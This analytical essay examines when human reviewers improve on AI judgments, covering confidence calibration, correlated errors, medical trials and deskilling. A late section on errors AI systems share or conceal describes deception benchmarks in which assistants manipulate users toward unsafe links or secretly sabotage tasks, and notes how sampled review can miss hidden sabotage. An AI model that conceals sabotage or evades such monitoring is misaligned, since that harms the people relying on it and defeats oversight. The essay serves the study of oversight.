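Some decisions consist of several judgments, and the AI may need help with only one of them. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the peer review of research papers into ten aspects. A language model rated every aspect, and a selection rule determined which ones a human would also rate. A statistical model then predicted the paper's final review score. On about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, this method did about as well as full human review while using 20% to 30% of the human input. The study treated the human ratings as correct, so it shows how to reproduce human judgment with less human input, but doesn't test whether people judge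 papers better than the AI.

Splitting a question into parts can also make the final answer less accurate. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each low-confidence question into smaller ones, ask people about the parts it was unsure of and assemble a final answer. On 20 factual searches, accuracy rose from 45% for the unaided human majority to 55%, because each fact could be looked up separately. On 12 graduate-level science questions, it fell from 50% to 8%. Most of these questions required weighing several pieces of expert knowledge together, and on some the AI was confident about every part but still reached the wrong answer.

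### Confident mistakes

Selective automation can correct only errors on scans where the classifier's confidence is below the threshold. In the example with 1,000 scans, 20 of the classifier's 50 errors are on scans above the threshold, which no radiologist sees. If the classifier were more confident in its mistakes, so that only 20 of its 50 errors were among the 80 uncertain scans, it would be right on 75% of those scans and the radiologist on 72.5%. Sending them to the radiologist would then raise the total from 50 errors to 52.

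An AI's confidence can help a hospital choose which scans to send to a human only if it is lower on wrong answers than on right ones. This property is called discrimination, and calibration doesn't guarantee it. A classifier that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence on every scan is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the hospital choose. The hospital can use past cases to fix poor calibration, but that won't separate right answers from wrong ones if the original scores don't. On the deception questions in Xu and colleagues' study, the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

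Language models often state high confidence in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories on questions whose supporting evidence was hard to find. Under the original scoring, the models stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers. A provisional rescoring, which reclassified some of the wrong answers, lowered that share to about 50%. Even at the lower figure, sending a human only the answers with confidence below 80 would have left about half of the errors unreviewed.

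A model's record on one task is weak evidence of whether its confidence can be trusted on another. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) studied systems that send a question to a larger AI model when a smaller one is unsure, which poses the same routing problem as sending it to a human. On difficult multilingual reasoning questions, 63% to 86% of the small models' most confident answers were wrong. The errors that the large models could have corrected were not concentrated among the low-confidence answers.

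How well a confidence threshold works also depends on the model. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request and to rate their confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings were almost perfectly calibrated and worked well for routing. Llama 405B was right only 76.3% of the time when it gave its highest rating, so a threshold would have let through confident predictions that were wrong nearly a quarter of the time.

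Asking the same question several times can give a better measure of confidence than asking the model how sure it is. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small Apple model that runs on the user's device stated an average confidence of about 99%, which is useless for setting a threshold. Agreement among five answers to the same question detected its errors better. Jain and colleagues' AI used a similar measure, with 50 runs. But repetition can't expose a mistake the model makes every time, and *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) found signs that some confident errors persist when the model's input or internal state changes slightly.

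The remaining check is to have radiologists read a random sample of the confident scans without seeing the AI's answer. In the example, 100 such readings would include about two of the classifier's errors, too few to improve accuracy much. Over several months, though, the readings would show whether the classifier is still right on 98% of the scans it decides alone. The hospital can't learn this from the uncertain scans it already sends to people.

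## What changes as the AI's lead grows

A hospital will probably replace its AI several times while its radiologists' skill hardly changes. Suppose a radiologist's typical error stays at 2 mm while the AI's falls from 2 mm to 1 mm, then 0.5 mm, then 0.2 mm. The table applies the formula for the best weights to each AI.

| AI's error relative to the radiologist's | Best weight on the radiologist, uncorrelated errors | Cut in error variance, uncorrelated errors | Cut in error variance, correlation of 0.2 | Correlation at which the radiologist adds nothing |
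|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 40% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 9% | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 6% | 0.3% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1% | None | 0.10 |

As the AI improves, the radiologist can help only if their errors are less and less correlated with the AI's. A correlation of 0.2 does little harm when the two are equally accurate, but it removes nearly all of the gain from the radiologist's review when the AI's error is a quarter of the radiologist's. Even a blinded radiologist looks at the same image as the AI, so a correlation below 0.1 may be impossible to achieve.

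Uncorrelated errors also become less valuable. Adding the radiologist to an AI with a typical error of 2 mm reduces that error to 1.4 mm. Adding the same radiologist, for the same reading time, to an AI with a typical error of 0.2 mm reduces it only to 0.199 mm.

The hospital also has to keep lowering the radiologist's weight as the AI improves. A weight of 20% is right when the AI's error is half the radiologist's. If the hospital keeps that weight, the combined estimate will have 28% more variance than the AI's estimate alone when the AI's error falls to a quarter of the radiologist's, and 4.6 times the AI's variance when it falls to a tenth. Radiologists who revise their own estimates would likewise have to move 80% of the way to the AI's figure at first, then 94% and 99% as the AI's error falls to those levels.

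### From helping the human to replacing the human

The correlation between the AI's errors and the reviewer's may rise as the AI improves. In the earlier example based on the model of Amin and colleagues, a doctor knew 40 of the 100 facts an AI could learn, plus 10 that it couldn't. When the AI has learned 50 facts, it typically shares 20 with the doctor, and their errors have a correlation of 0.40. When it has learned all 100, they share 40 and the correlation is 0.57. Over the same period, the correlation at which the doctor adds nothing falls from 1 to 0.71. Blinding can't prevent the rise in correlation, because it comes from the facts they both know.

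Someone who combined the two judgments perfectly would still benefit from the doctor's 10 extra facts, which would reduce the squared error by 9%. Amin and colleagues show that the AI alone is never the best arrangement when the judgments are combined perfectly. But a doctor who ignores the correlation between the two judgments counts the shared facts twice. When the AI knows 50 facts, that doctor's squared error with the AI's help is 30% lower than either achieves alone. When the AI knows all 100, the doctor's error with its help is 2% higher than the AI's alone. The AI alone becomes the better choice once it knows roughly 95 of the facts.

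Whether the AI helps people while it is still less accurate than they are depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The table gives the most accurate arrangement for three amounts of overlap, using the model's formulas for a person who neglects correlation. It assumes that what the person observes about the case is as informative as what they knew beforehand. The table gives the AI's precision (one divided by its error variance) relative to the person's.

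| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1.00 | Never | Above 1.00 |

A weak AI improves the person's accuracy if the overlap is less than half, because it brings more new information than old. If the overlap is more than half, a weak AI makes the person less accurate, because double-counting does more harm than the few new facts do good. When the overlap is very high, the AI's advice never helps the person before the AI becomes the more accurate judge. Even at 45% overlap, the AI alone is more accurate than the person using its advice once its typical error is about 20% smaller than the person's own.

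Amin and colleagues call automation inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. That conclusion also assumes that the overlap stays the same as the AI improves, although Kong and colleagues estimated only about half as much overlap for GPT-4o as for the weaker Llama model. It also assumes that the AI can become accurate enough to pass the threshold. In the example, the AI may learn every fact available to it before it reaches that point. If the doctor knew 20 facts, instead of 10, that only someone in the room can know, the doctor with the AI's help would still have a 6% lower squared error than an AI that had learned all 100.

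The model assumes that people give the AI all the weight its accuracy would deserve if its errors were unrelated to theirs. In the experiments described earlier, radiologists and members of the public gave AI evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight, so the AI would probably overtake real teams sooner than the model predicts.

### Experiments with weaker and stronger AI

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues fits the prediction that teams lose their advantage when the AI becomes the better judge. Where the human was the better judge, human-AI teams beat the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, teams fell 0.54 short of the AI but still beat people working alone by 0.74. These last two figures suggest that the AI led by about 1.3 standard deviations and that teams closed a little under 60% of the gap. If teams always closed the same share, their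 shortfall would grow in proportion to the AI's lead. The comparison can't confirm this, because it groups experiments by which judge was better and not by how much.

The experiments mostly tested classifiers and other AI that doesn't generate text. About 85% of the results concern choices between fixed options. On tasks where people created something, such as text or an image, teams of people and AI did 0.19 standard deviations better than either alone, though chance could explain that gain. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss across all the experiments, 0.23 standard deviations, disappears if the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023.

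In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature, select 420 papers and extract the results. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of the better of the person or the AI working alone. With outliers excluded, the shortfall was 0.20. The increase from 0.23 in the earlier analysis to 0.35 is not evidence that teams are falling further behind, because the uncertainty intervals overlap widely and the studies differ.

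The update finds that AI raised people's performance more where the AI was stronger than the human, but doesn't report whether the shortfall relative to the AI was larger there. Only 54 of its 451 experiments measured the AI alone. It includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test models that newer ones have since replaced.

Campagner and colleagues collected seven medical datasets on independent-first review, in which doctors answered, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns are calculated from the counts they report.

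| Task | Doctors before seeing the AI | AI alone | Doctors after | Kept their right answer when the AI was wrong | Adopted the AI's answer when only it was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Risk of bleeding in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
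| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

In the four tasks where the AI was more accurate than the doctors, the doctors improved but stayed less accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. In the other three tasks, the doctors ended up more accurate than both the AI and their own first answers.

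In the four tasks where the AI was stronger, doctors lost accuracy mainly because they rejected its correct advice about two times in three. They were not giving in to the AI, since they kept 86% of their correct answers when it contradicted them, compared with 69% in the other three tasks. A serious weakness of this comparison is that the AI was simulated in all four tasks where it was stronger, while two of the other three used a real system, and doctors may have trusted the two kinds differently.

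### Doctors and language models since 2023

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports the best-known case of doctors failing to benefit from a stronger AI. At the end of 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and a random half could use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

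The trial could not rule out a modest benefit, because the 95% interval for the difference between the two groups of doctors ran from −4 to 8 points. The AI's score came from only three runs through the cases, using instructions the researchers had refined beforehand. The doctors wrote their own instructions, and many had rarely or never used GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that nobody tested the proposed explanations for the doctors' small gain, which include poor prompting and attachment to a first diagnosis.

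On these figures, the doctors closed about a ninth of the gap between themselves and GPT-4. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors with a customised GPT-4 closed about half the gap or more. The two trials used similar cases and the same generation of model, so the size of the gap doesn't by itself determine how much of it doctors can close. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another trial, in which doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

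In a newer experiment, doctors became more accurate with help from a stronger AI but remained less accurate than the AI alone. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The counts in the paper imply that the AI alone was right on 644 of the 736 answers, or 87.5%.

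Compared with accepting every AI answer, the doctors' judgment corrected 31 errors and introduced 67. Someone who always chose correctly between the doctor's first answer and the AI's would have been right on 94%. The doctors' first answers therefore contained useful information, but the doctors could not reliably tell when to rely on it.

This AI ran on Llama 4 Scout, which is well behind today's best models. On a larger set of questions, the same system scored 93.0% when it ran on GPT-5. If the AI had reached 93% in the experiment and the doctors had responded to its right and wrong answers as before, their final accuracy would have been about 86%, leaving them 7 points behind the AI instead of 5. Each extra point of AI accuracy would have added only about 0.56 points to the doctors' accuracy. The ideal judge's advantage over the AI would have shrunk from 6.5 points to 3.7.

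Doctors might adapt to a better AI, but its remaining errors might also be harder to spot. Doctors kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. If most of a better model's mistakes appear to be supported by its sources, reviewers will lose one of the signs they use to catch errors.

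Other recent work compares doctors and AI only when each works alone. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a system called Doctorina named the correct diagnosis more often than each of eight doctors, by 7 to 47 percentage points, on about 30 primary-care cases. This comparison measures the AI's lead but not how much a doctor could add to the AI's accuracy. The broad test by Xu and colleagues found that members of the general public could add almost nothing.

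None of these studies followed the same reviewers through successive AI models. The evidence that reviewers contribute less over time therefore comes from the mathematics and from comparing different experiments.

### How fast the lead is growing

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete with 50% success, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025 and has reached 27 hours for the best public models, though the 27-hour figure comes from newer and harder tasks.

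AI progress may be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

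These figures don't measure how quickly an AI's errors fall on a task such as reading mammograms. A model that can work on software for 27 hours may be no better at recognising a faint tumour. Still, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) found in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that where AI has overtaken experts, it has usually taken one to two years to go from well below their level to matching or exceeding it. If an AI started level with a radiologist and halved its typical error every year, the best weight to give the radiologist's judgement would fall from 50% to under 2% in three years, even if their errors were uncorrelated.

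The AI's lead may also grow because reviewers lose skill, even if the AI stays the same. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced endoscopists whose hospitals had introduced AI for colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the share of patients in whom they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. The decline may not reflect lost skill, because the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures did not clearly decline.

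### What would slow the trend

The reviewer's contribution lasts longest if it comes from information the AI can't get. In the example with 100 facts, suppose the doctor stops learning 20 of the facts the AI knows and uses the time to learn 10 more from the patient. The doctor now knows 40 facts instead of 50 and is less accurate alone. But with the AI's help, the doctor's squared error is 8% lower than the AI's alone, instead of 2% higher, even though the doctor still neglects the correlation. A hospital with a very accurate AI may therefore gain more by having a doctor examine and question the patient than by having the doctor read the same scan as the AI.

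The update by Vaccaro and colleagues offers some support for this. Teams did better relative to the stronger partner when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. The finding is exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too.

Better training could help reviewers benefit more from the AI's greater accuracy. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 of them had any condition in which participants were told whether their answers were right. With both this feedback and explanations from the AI, human–AI teams outperformed the better of the human or AI working alone by about 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by about 0.31. The uncertainty range for the first estimate includes a small loss, and no experiment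 in the set varied feedback directly.

Training reviewers helps less as the AI improves, because even a perfectly trained reviewer can correct only the errors that remain. Reviewers also learn less from feedback, because they see fewer of the AI's errors. A radiologist who learns the outcome of 1,000 scans will see 50 errors from an AI that is 95% accurate, but only 10 from one that is 99% accurate.

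The AI's lead may grow more slowly on tasks without checkable answers. Developers have improved AI at coding and mathematics partly by using reinforcement learning to reward answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is harder to verify. METR's November evaluation included some of these tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

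Where nobody can check the answers, an organisation can't measure how accurate its reviewers and the AI are, or how often both make the same mistakes. It then has no reliable way to decide how much weight to give the reviewer's judgment, or to notice when that weight should fall. This is easier in cancer screening, because biopsies and later scans eventually reveal most of the right answers. Those results also give developers the data they need to keep improving the AI.

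## When average accuracy is the wrong measure

A hospital may still want some independent reviewers after its AI becomes far more accurate than they are. An accuracy score counts a missed cancer and a harmless false alarm as one error each. It also doesn't measure whether anyone else would notice the AI's mistakes, or whether reviewers will still be able to do the job in five years.

### What it costs to find an error

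Suppose the AI's answer stands unless a blind reviewer disagrees, in which case the scan gets a second look. Assume for now that a second look always settles the case. If the AI's accuracy is a, the reviewer's is h and their errors are uncorrelated, the number of second looks needed to find one AI error is

1 + [a / (1 − a)] × [(1 − h) / h]

| AI's accuracy | Reviewer's accuracy | Second looks per 1,000 scans | AI errors found | Second looks per error found |
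|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 320 | 35 | 9 |
| 99% | 70% | 304 | 7 | 43 |
| 99.9% | 70% | 300 | 0.7 | 429 |
| 95% | 50% | 500 | 25 | 20 |

The reviewer in the last row is useless. An AI that is 95% accurate makes one error in every 20 scans, so the hospital would do as well by choosing scans for a second look at random.

The first readings cost money too. Without a reviewer, the hospital could find 35 of the 95% accurate AI's errors by taking a second look at 700 random scans. With the 70% accurate reviewer, it needs only 320 second looks but also 1,000 first readings. The reviewer therefore saves money only if a first reading costs less than 38% as much as a second look. The general formula for this limit is a(2h − 1), where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the reviewer's. The limit hardly changes as the AI improves, but it rises to 72% for a radiologist who is right 88% of the time.

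If a first reading takes one minute and a second look takes five, finding one error takes about 74 minutes of work when the AI is 95% accurate and 6 hours when it is 99% accurate. If only one error in ten is dangerous, finding a dangerous one takes 60 hours with the better AI. That much work may be worthwhile to catch a cancer in time, but it is clearly too much for a misfiled form. The time needed also depends on which errors the reviewer notices. A reviewer who is right on 70% of all scans but spots 95% of the dangerous errors would find a dangerous one every 44 hours.

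The assumption that a second look settles the case correctly matters a great deal. The 95% accurate AI is right on 285 of the 320 disputed scans, so a second look that is right less than 89% of the time adds more errors than it removes. With the 99% accurate AI, the second look must be right about 98% of the time to break even. The blind tie-breakers studied by Berger and colleagues were far less accurate than that. At their average rates, they would correct about 16 of the 95% accurate AI's errors on the disputed scans and create about 83 new ones. The hospital would need a test more reliable than another opinion, such as a biopsy or a different kind of scan, and those have costs and risks for the patient.

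Blind review can be worth the expense only where a severe error is possible, so a hospital can reserve it for those cases. It can also use the AI's confidence to choose scans for a second look, which requires no first reading by a person. This method fails if the AI is confident in its worst mistakes.

### Errors that AI systems share or conceal

A second AI could do the first readings at far lower cost than a person. Suppose it is also 95% accurate, but repeats 45 of the first AI's 50 errors. The two disagree on only 10 scans, and the first AI is wrong on 5 of them. That is one error found for every two second looks, but the other 45 errors go unnoticed. A human who is right 70% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to either AI's, would catch about 32 of those 45. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor, although they did not test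 this.

The human's advantage disappears if people miss the same errors as the AI. This advantage depends on the reviewer's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong, which can be far below their average accuracy. The table holds the AI's accuracy at 95% and the reviewer's overall accuracy at 70%.

| Reviewer's accuracy on the AI's errors | AI errors found per 1,000 scans | Second looks per error found |
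|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35 | 9 |
| 30% | 15 | 19 |
| 10% | 5 | 52 |

In the last row, the reviewer is a worse guide to the AI's errors than a random sample would be. Errors that an AI has concealed could easily fall in that row, because they look right to a person.

The deception questions in the study by Xu and colleagues give some idea of how well people detect concealment. Members of the public and GPT-5-mini read records of AI assistants at work and judged whether each assistant was deceiving someone. In Hidden Agenda, an assistant posed as a helpful tutor while trying to get the user to do something unsafe, such as click a suspicious link. In Web of Lies, some assistants defended wrong answers to factual questions. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent did an ordinary task, such as booking travel, and sometimes also did a harmful one in secret.

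| Dataset | Cases | Human majority | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 60 | 83% | 82% |
| Web of Lies | 60 | 73% | 82% |
| SHADE-Arena | 64 | 42% | 58% |

Humans led on Hidden Agenda by a single case. Over all three datasets, the human majority was right on 121 of 184 cases and the AI on 135. On SHADE-Arena, both did worse than someone who called every record deceptive would have done, because about two thirds of the full set of 106 records contained successful sabotage.

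People and the AI noticed different things. In Hidden Agenda, people caught social manipulation, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats, such as disguised links. In SHADE-Arena, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud, and the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations, such as a wrong amount in an allocation. Xu and colleagues therefore consider deception detection a promising area for combining people and AI.

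Looking for disagreements would not work on SHADE-Arena, however. People and the AI disagreed on about 60% of the records, with one right and the other wrong. Combined with their accuracies, this implies that the AI was wrong less often when they disagreed (roughly 37% of records) than when they agreed (roughly 50%). A better plan would be to give each judge the kind of threat it is good at spotting, but Xu and colleagues identified these strengths by reading a small number of cases afterwards.

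Letting an AI frame the question for the reviewer can be worse than showing its answer. Among the cases where GPT-5-mini had the lowest confidence, 17 concerned deception. Unaided majorities were right on 9 of them. When the AI first split each case into smaller questions, the final answer was wrong on all 17, because the questions covered the surface topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and never whether the assistant was acting suspiciously. When people instead saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, the majority was right on 13. In some of these cases, seeing that the AI had flagged possible deception made people reconsider behaviour they would otherwise have dismissed. Seventeen cases are too few to settle whether reviewers looking for deception should work without seeing the AI's answers, but in these cases they did worse without them.

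Blind review of a sample of cases can be enough to find a shared error that keeps recurring. If an AI misses a type of tumour that appears on 1 in 1,000 scans, a sample of 10,000 blind readings will contain about ten examples, and a reviewer who is right on 70% of them will disagree with the AI on about seven. The disputed scans would then need a second look to separate those seven from about 3,000 mistaken objections. A hundred hospitals using the same AI could share the work by reading 100 scans each.

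If an AI agent hides one act of sabotage among thousands of actions, reviewers who check 2% of them at random have a 2% chance of looking at it. This is the strongest argument for reviewing every action, at least where one such act could be disastrous. Full review still depends on reviewers being able to recognise sabotage, which an organisation can test beforehand by planting known examples.

### Whether answering first protects skill

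Reviewers who rely on AI may lose the ability to work without it. Robert Wachter, a physician quoted in Scientific American, says even highly skilled professionals might get worse at their jobs as they come to depend on AI. The best-known evidence is the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in which experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in a smaller share of unassisted procedures after AI was introduced. HMP Global Learning Network reports a drop of 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding a growth were 31% lower. But the study compared the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after, so other changes during that time could have contributed to the drop.

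A later trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
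|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced group's unadjusted odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before it, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher, so differences between the patients could have affected the result. The interval excludes a fall as large as the 31% in the earlier study, but it overlaps with that study's interval, so both results are compatible with a smaller loss.

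The trials also measured different things. Much of what AI adds in colonoscopy is the detection of very small growths, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, but the Norwegian measure ignores polyps under 5 mm. AI did not improve the experienced endoscopists' detection rate in Norway, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. Their last phase took place, on average, about a year after they joined the trial, so it can't show the effects of a decade of use. Among inexperienced endoscopists, improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill caused by using AI.

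Experiments show that using language models can worsen people's unaided performance in the short term. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that gave answers on request. When the researchers removed the assistant without warning, those who had used it did worse on the next three problems than those who had never had it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 per minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people who ask for help may be less able to begin with.

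Checking other people's claims is closer to a reviewer's job. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which AI improved people's accuracy while they used it, but over several weeks their accuracy on new claims declined when measured immediately after they used it. According to the paper, experiments that test people right after brief AI use do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

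Answering before seeing the AI's answer should help in principle, since a radiologist who first reads each scan unaided keeps practising. The most direct test is discouraging. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. In one experiment with 268 participants, people chose a meal, then saw a recommendation and explanation from a simulated AI that was always right, and could change their answer. Later questions tested whether they had learned the underlying fact, such as that avocados are a source of fat.

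The learning score is the share of possible improvement that people achieved. People who answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation scored 0.12. Those who were told only whether their answer was right scored 0.16, a difference that chance could explain, and those who also received a short explanation scored 0.35. Answering first improved people's decisions at the time but didn't teach them anything extra.

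In another experiment, people saw the AI's explanation without a recommendation and had to work out the answer themselves. They scored 0.34, and Gajos and Mamykina later replicated the result. Having to use the information seems to have mattered more than committing to an answer beforehand. This is another reason to show radiologists relevant facts from the AI and withhold its recommendation.

Other experiments give more support to answering first. *Struggle First, Prompt Later* (2025) reports that people remembered complex material better if they tried to answer before using AI, though it did not measure long-term memory. *Impact of Guidance and Interaction Strategies for LLM Use on Learner Performance* (2023) found similar exam scores whether or not students had solved problems before using the AI, but cites a larger study in which trying first helped.

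The time available can reverse the effect. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people wrote an essay recommending a decision based on conflicting documents. With 30 minutes, people who started without a language model wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents than those who had one from the start, but with 10 minutes, those who had the model from the start wrote better essays. A radiologist with a long queue may be closer to the 10-minute condition.

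All these experiments tested novices who were learning something or doing an unfamiliar task. A hospital needs to know whether answering first helps experts keep a skill they already have, and the reason to think so is mostly the plausible idea that practice helps. Even if it does, radiologists may not need to practise on every scan. Regular unaided sessions might be enough, although nobody has established how many.

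Some ways to protect skill don't require answering first. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) let people practise fractions with an AI assistant and then tested them without it. Some participants received regular feedback on how much they had relied on the assistant and what that meant for their learning. The feedback halved the odds that they would ask for a complete answer and raised their odds of success on the unaided test by about 50%. Awarding more points for answers reached with less help made no detectable difference. The experiment had 704 participants, but it too studied how people learn a skill rather than how experts maintain one.

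### Blind samples as measurement

A hospital can also use blind readings to measure its reviewers and its AI without giving the readings a vote. Radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's output, the AI's answers stand, and the hospital compares both with the truth once biopsies or later scans reveal it. (It would presumably still follow up if a radiologist saw an obvious cancer.)

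The blind readings cannot serve as the ground truth for scoring the AI. If errors are uncorrelated, a reviewer who is right 70% of the time agrees with a 95% accurate AI on 68% of scans and with a 99% accurate one on 69.6%. Removing four fifths of the AI's errors would therefore raise agreement by only 1.6 percentage points. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring both people and the AI against a separate set of high-quality labels. If they had scored the AI against the human majority instead, its accuracy would have appeared to be about 73% rather than 87.7%, assuming uncorrelated errors.

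A hospital that wants to measure only the AI's accuracy needs reliable answers for a random sample of scans and doesn't need the blind readings. It needs those readings to learn how accurate its reviewers are unaided, how much their errors overlap with the AI's, and on which kinds of scan they still do better. Jain and colleagues could find the group of sentences on which people beat the AI because people had rated every sentence unaided.

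Blind samples would also reveal a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* argues that hospitals should measure doctors' performance both with and without AI, because the model's accuracy doesn't reveal either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in radiologists' unaided accuracy from 88% to 84%, a hospital needs about 1,200 blind readings before the fall and as many after it. For a department that reads 100,000 scans a year, one such sample a year is just over 1% of the work. Detecting a fall to 80% would take only about 330 readings each time. These figures are for the department as a whole, and judging each radiologist separately would take far more readings.

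The hospital has to repeat the measurement because both the reviewers and the AI change. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a moving target because practice changed both their raters' accuracy and the effect of the AI's help.

Radiologists who know that a reading will not affect a patient may read less carefully, which would make them look less accurate than they are. One remedy is to mix the sampled scans with others where their reading does count, without telling them which are which.
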